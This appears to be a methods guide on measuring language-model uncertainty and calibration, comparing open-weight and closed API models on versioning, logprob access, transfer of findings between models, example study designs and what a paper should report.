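As APIs stop returning logprobs, outsiders will still be able to detect large changes to closed models, but small changes will become much harder to detect.

Suppose an update raises a token's probability from 0.50 to 0.52, which raises its logprob by 0.039. If the logprob normally varies between requests with a standard deviation of 0.02, ten requests before the update and ten after it are enough to show the difference clearly. A researcher who sees only text has to count how often the token appears, and would need about 9,800 samples from each period for an 80% chance of detecting the same update.

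Border inputs recover much of this sensitivity, but only where the API accepts a temperature at or near 0 and shows the first token the model produces. For models with a fixed temperature, such as GPT-6 Astra, the test by Miao and colleagues is affordable if run less often. At their prices, an hourly audit would cost $26 to $420 a year, and a daily audit about $1 to $18.

Some OpenAI models, such as GPT-6.1 Terra, appear to return logprobs only when reasoning is off. A researcher whose study uses reasoning may still be able to detect some changes by sending the hourly "x" with reasoning off, because new weights would probably change the output in both modes. This would miss a change that affects only the reasoning mode, and it assumes that OpenAI uses the same weights for both. Researchers planning a long study on one of these models should start collecting logprobs on the first day, because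 they can't collect a baseline after the model has changed.

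## Choosing a model and stating what the result covers

Open-weight models suit questions about how output distributions behave, while a closed model suits questions about that particular product. A study that tests only one model, of either kind, does not support a claim about language models in general.

### What closed models can support

The most detailed argument for open weights comes from Michaelov and colleagues, who describe three obstacles to drawing conclusions from a closed model.

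API-only models have a versioning problem. Two requests under the same model name may reach different systems, and once the company retires a model, nobody outside the company can repeat the work.

A closed product's answers come from the whole system, which may include a hidden system prompt, web search, filters and several models. A good score may therefore be weak evidence of how good the model inside it is, which is called the credit assignment problem. For example, a language model connected to a calculator does better at arithmetic than the same model alone.

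The information restriction problem is the familiar one that the company returns only text or a few probabilities.

Which of these matter depends on the goal of the research.

| Goal | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Show that some system can do a task | Enough | Enough |
| Produce a solution that people can check, such as a proof | Enough | Enough |
| Measure how a model behaves | Only if the version is stable | Enough |
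| Compare models | Only if the researcher can also separate the model from the product | Enough |
| Explain behavior from a model's outputs | Only if the missing probabilities are also available | Enough |
| Explain behavior from a model's internals | Not enough | Sometimes enough |

The last row is marked "sometimes" because weights don't show where a behavior came from. Suppose a model is unsure about the dates of obscure battles. A researcher can measure that uncertainty with open weights, but needs the training data to find out how often each date appeared in it, and checkpoints to see whether the uncertainty fell during training.

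Few models come with both their weights and their training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full data recipe. Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM remain the usual choices, and a Swiss public consortium has also released the weights, data and training code of a national model.

Open weights fix the model version only when the researcher controls the files or has checked the hosted model against them. Gao and colleagues tested 31 hosted endpoints and found that 11 differed from the published weights, which contradicts Michaelov and colleagues' claim that companies hosting open-weight models resolve the versioning problem.

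The versioning problem is also smaller for dated snapshots than the argument suggests. Chauvin and colleagues saw no alarms on OpenAI's 19 endpoints in almost seven endpoint-years of monitoring. Measurements of a snapshot over two weeks therefore probably all come from one model. They remain a valid record after the model is gone, although no one can then repeat them or use the model to study a new question. Missing probabilities are harder to get around, because careful record-keeping can't supply them.

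### The case for studying closed models anyway

Hundreds of millions of people use products such as ChatGPT and Gemini, and a study of Qwen may provide little evidence about the answers those products give. Michaelov and colleagues accept much of this objection and consider closed models appropriate for studying how AI products affect people and for documenting harms, since even one harmful answer can matter.

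Researchers can sometimes download the same model that a deployed service runs. According to Mozilla, eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens on OpenRouter in August 2026 had open weights. OpenRouter's figures cover only the requests it routes and leave out the companies' own apps, so they don't show which models most people use.

Researchers use both open-weight and API-only models. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21 million full-text papers for language models that the researchers had actually used. Among papers from the first half of 2026 that used a single model family, 44.0% used an open-weight one. Among papers that used several families, 87.2% included at least one open-weight family.

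A separate objection to open-weight models is that the best models are closed, and some behavior may appear only in the best models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap in days by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

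The lag grows every day until the next open release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Companies may also have reached these scores earlier with models they haven't released.

Other measures show longer gaps. The research group Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January on its general index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that the gap in cybersecurity was six to seven months in October. The top open-weight model then, GLM-5.3, scored 160, while the leading closed models scored 171. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, caution that some of these scores come from only a few tests.

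Public tests may also overstate the abilities of open models. An older comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found that open models lagged by four to six months on nine public benchmarks and by eight to ten months on eight private ones. One possible reason is that developers can train on public questions or similar ones. Epoch AI also gave six models 11 tasks from its staff's work, and Mantell and Stewart report that the open-weight models struggled even on the well-defined tasks.

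A lag of three to seven months is a weak reason to avoid open-weight models. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores about the same as Claude Fable 5.1, which was at or near the frontier in September 2026. If Fable 5.1 was worth studying then, a model with similar scores is worth studying in December. By the end of a year-long project, newer models will have overtaken the one studied, whether it was open or closed.

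But that defense applies only to researchers who use the best open models, and few do. In Dunivin's count, the Kimi family appears in 19 of the 16,125 single-family papers from 2026, compared with 3,544 for Qwen and 1,382 for Llama. Hardware is one likely reason. Mozilla puts the best model that runs on one server ten index points below the top score, and the best that runs on one GPU 23 points below. The 93-day figure therefore doesn't show that an 8-billion-parameter model is close to the frontier.

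Michaelov and colleagues reply that reported performance alone is generally not a good reason to choose a closed model over an open-weight one, because the reports are subject to the same three problems. A task that no open-weight model can do at all would be a reasonable exception. For most work on uncertainty, the capability gap matters less than whether the finding holds across models, which researchers can test directly.

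### Whether findings carry over

Chlenski and colleagues found a median $r^2$ of 0.67 between the log-odds of open-weight and closed models, and 0.65 among open-weight models alone. For the effect of removing a sentence from the prompt, both medians were 0.40. Open-weight models therefore predicted closed models about as well as they predicted each other. But any single model predicts another only moderately well, which is a reason to test several models, whether open-weight or closed.

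Models from the same family were not always the most similar. Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B had an $r^2$ of 0.96, but GPT-4o had a slightly higher $r^2$ with Llama 3.3 70B (0.85) than with GPT-4.1 (0.84).

Similarities between models' internals can also mislead researchers. Attention is the part of a model that determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. Chlenski and colleagues compared the average attention each sentence received across the open-weight models and found a median $r^2$ of 0.90, but attention explained less than 1% of the variation in how much removing a sentence changed the answer. A researcher who finds the same attention pattern in five open models therefore learns very little about which sentences affect a sixth model's answers.

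Tools trained to detect errors carry over better to new models. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) trained a detector of unsupported text on the output of five models and tested it on a sixth, repeating this until each of the six had been the test model. The average AUC was 0.808, compared with 0.840 on models the detector had seen. The lowest was 0.781, on GPT-4. Changing the dataset reduced the AUC more than changing the model did. It was 0.744 when the detector was trained on one dataset and tested on another, and 0.634 when the two were swapped.

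The number of models an estimator is trained on also matters. *Pinocchio* (2026) presents an uncertainty estimator for closed models and applies it to thirteen models it was not trained on, including GPT-6 Astra. Training on several models instead of one raised the AUROC on new models by 0.12 to 0.21, which suggests that uncertainty does not look the same in every model.

Using one model's probabilities as a surrogate for another's has had mixed results. In 2023, *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show* found that a surrogate's probabilities gave better confidence estimates than the original model's stated confidence, even when the surrogate was as weak as Llama 2 13B. In 2026, King and colleagues found that a surrogate was no better than guessing at telling an agent's successes from its failures on programming tasks. The two studies used very different tasks, so they don't show that surrogates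 got worse, but the older result doesn't justify using a surrogate without testing it.

These results support applying a ranking, such as "answers with higher entropy are more often wrong", to a new model once it has held in several models and on more than one kind of text, but not reusing numerical values such as thresholds. A detector can rank the new model's answers well and still flag far too many of them at the old threshold of, say, 1.5 nats.

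### Access beyond the public API

The most direct solution would be to read a closed model's logits, but no public scheme is known to offer them to independent researchers.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter commits the makers of the most capable models to give independent evaluators access, including to the models' reasoning traces and to versions with the fewest safety measures. Charnock and colleagues point out that the code doesn't specify what "appropriate" access means in practice. Whether an evaluator gets logits therefore depends largely on what the company agrees to. The access is also for assessing severe risks, so the code doesn't provide it to someone studying token entropy for its own sake.

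Government bodies get access to closed models for their own tests through agreements with companies, but these agreements don't entitle a university group to the same outputs. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, has tracked frontier models' cyber capabilities since 2023. It describes open-weight models as a dependable base once they are in use.

The research services that provide logits run open-weight models. Michaelov and colleagues list the National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States and a European counterpart, eDIF, which both offer free access to models' internal states. A researcher who needs a closed model's logits would have to negotiate with the company, and should settle in advance whether the agreement allows them to publish the raw values.

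### Three studies

**Token entropy as a sign of false statements.** To test whether a model's output entropy is higher when it writes something false, a researcher needs the entropy at particular tokens. In "The treaty was signed in 1648", uncertainty about the date should raise the entropy at the year, while high entropy after "was" may only mean that "concluded" fit as well as "signed". A top-k list leaves the entropy uncertain when many years are plausible, so the study needs open weights.

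One model isn't enough because models differ so much. Qwen3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and an OLMo model would cover three developers at modest cost. OLMo's training data would also let the researcher check whether high entropy is associated with facts that were rare in training. The questions should come from at least two sources because detectors are much less accurate on new datasets.

The study should also include perplexity as a baseline. Perplexity needs only the logprobs of the generated tokens, yet in one comparison in *The Origins of Stochasticity* it had an AUROC of 0.710, against 0.694 for average token entropy. The entropy score's calibration error in that comparison was 57%, so it should not be read as a probability of being wrong. If the results agree across the three models, the study can report that entropy at the factual tokens was associated with errors in these models on these questions,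 but it can't give a threshold for GPT-6.

**Multiple-choice calibration of a deployed model.** Suppose a hospital plans to use a closed model and wants to know whether the model's confidence is justified. The hospital can't learn this from results on Llama, so the researcher should test the closed model itself, with the settings the hospital will use.

If that model returns logprobs at those settings, five per answer are usually enough. If it returns them only with reasoning off, and the hospital will leave reasoning on, the researcher has to sample multiple answers instead and measure confidence as the share that match the most common answer.

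Estimating probabilities by sampling can make a perfectly calibrated model look miscalibrated. Suppose the model gives its favorite answer a probability of 0.7 on every question and is right 70% of the time. With 20 samples per question, the share of samples that give this answer will often be 0.6 or 0.8 by chance. If the questions are grouped by that share, accuracy is still 70% in each group, so the measured calibration error is about 0.08 instead of zero. With 100 samples per question, it is still about 0.04.

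Splitting the samples removes most of this error. The researcher uses the first half to pick each question's most common answer and put the question in a bin, then uses the second half to estimate that answer's probability. In the example, that answer's share of the second half averages about 0.70 in every bin, which matches the accuracy.

A study's result covers one model at one set of settings. GPT-4.1 is convenient because it returns logprobs, but it is due to be shut down in January 2027, so a calibration study of it in December 2026 would help few hospitals.

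Suppose a researcher asks a chatbot the same questions about an election every week for a year. Model updates are part of what this researcher wants to observe, though they would ruin most studies. The study should therefore use the app itself or the API alias that tracks the app's model, since a fixed snapshot would hide the changes users experience.

The app and the API can give different answers because the app may add a system prompt, web search and memories of past conversations. To study what users see, researchers need to use the app, with a new account and memory turned off. Asking each of fifty questions ten times a week produces 26,000 answers a year, which is enough to show a gradual trend or identify the week in which a sudden shift happened.

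If the answers change in June, the cause could be a new model, a new system prompt or different search results. Asking a dated snapshot the same questions through the API helps narrow down the cause, and a self-hosted open-weight model can serve as a control for the marking. The paper can report that the answers changed and when, but not that the model changed its opinion.

### Measuring a mechanism on open weights and checking it on a closed model

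Researchers can change the prompt on any model, so they can use prompt changes to combine evidence from open-weight and closed models. They measure what a change does inside the open-weight models, predict its effect on the generated text, and test that prediction on the closed model.

Suppose the hypothesis is that models make more factual errors when missing context leaves no candidate for the first token of the answer clearly more probable than the others.

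1. Write 300 questions, each with a short passage that contains the answer. Make a second version of each passage without the key sentence.
2. Run both versions on several open-weight models and record how much the token entropy rises at the start of the answer.
3. Sample 20 answers to each version from the same models, and check that disagreement among the answers rises most where entropy rose most. If it doesn't, disagreement is a poor stand-in for entropy and the closed test would be meaningless.
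4. Write down the prediction for the closed model before sending it any requests. For instance, disagreement should rise more on the 150 questions where the open models' entropy rose most than on the other 150.
5. Sample 20 answers to each version from the closed model, which takes 12,000 requests, and mark them for accuracy.

If the closed model's disagreement rises by 15 percentage points in the first group and 5 in the second, the prediction holds. If it rises by 10 in both, the missing sentence affects the closed model's answers, but the open models' entropy doesn't predict which questions it affects most. Comparing each question with and without the sentence also weakens the objection that some questions are hard for every model.

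The effect is likely to be modest even if the hypothesis is right, because sentence effects in open models explained only about 40% of the variation in closed ones. A model that reasons or searches before answering may also recover the missing fact, so those features should be off where the company allows it.

A successful prediction shows that the closed model responds to missing context the same way the open models do. It doesn't show that token entropy rose in the closed model, because other processes could produce the same pattern. The paper should report the entropy result for the open models only, and the change in answers for both the open and closed models.

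### What to report

Michaelov and colleagues provide a checklist based on three questions. Does any main claim depend on a model behaving the same way beyond the study? If so, is the system clearly identified, stable and available for others to test? Does the paper give enough information about the model to justify the claim?

If outsiders can reach a model only through an API, the answer to the second question is generally no. The checklist then calls for a strong justification, such as the need to study a product that many people use. Michaelov and colleagues think it is fair to reject a paper that lacks one. They knew of only one research venue with a policy on closed models. ACL Rolling Review, a peer-review system for language research, advises reviewers not to demand closed models as baselines.

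A study of output probabilities needs more detail than the checklist asks for. The table combines its requirements with the details that affect probabilities.

| Item | API-only model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Requested and returned names; snapshot or alias | Hash of the weights, tokenizer and chat template |
| Where it ran | Host, interface and any gateway | Download source, software versions, GPU type and numerical precision |
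| Dates | First and last request, and any announced change between them | Download date and dates of the runs |
| Input | Full prompts, including the system prompt | The same, plus the final token IDs |
| Settings | Temperature, top_p, reasoning effort and output format, noting any that the company fixes | The same, plus batch size |
| Probabilities | k, average tail mass and share of positions with a tail mass above 1% | Whether the values precede temperature and filtering |
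| Normal variation | Spread across identical requests | Difference between two batch sizes or machines |
| Stored outputs | Every raw response, with logprobs and errors | Every text with its logprobs and entropies, and a sample of full vectors |

The paper should publish the stored outputs where the license allows. For a retired model, they are all that a later researcher can reanalyze.

The main claim should be no broader than the results in the table. Claiming that "language models are overconfident about medicine" would require testing many models on several sets of questions. A study of one closed model can support the claim that a named snapshot, accessed through OpenAI's API with reasoning off between 3 and 20 March, was overconfident by six points on 500 multiple-choice questions in English. Those details let a hospital that uses the same model with reasoning on see that it needs to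 run its own test.
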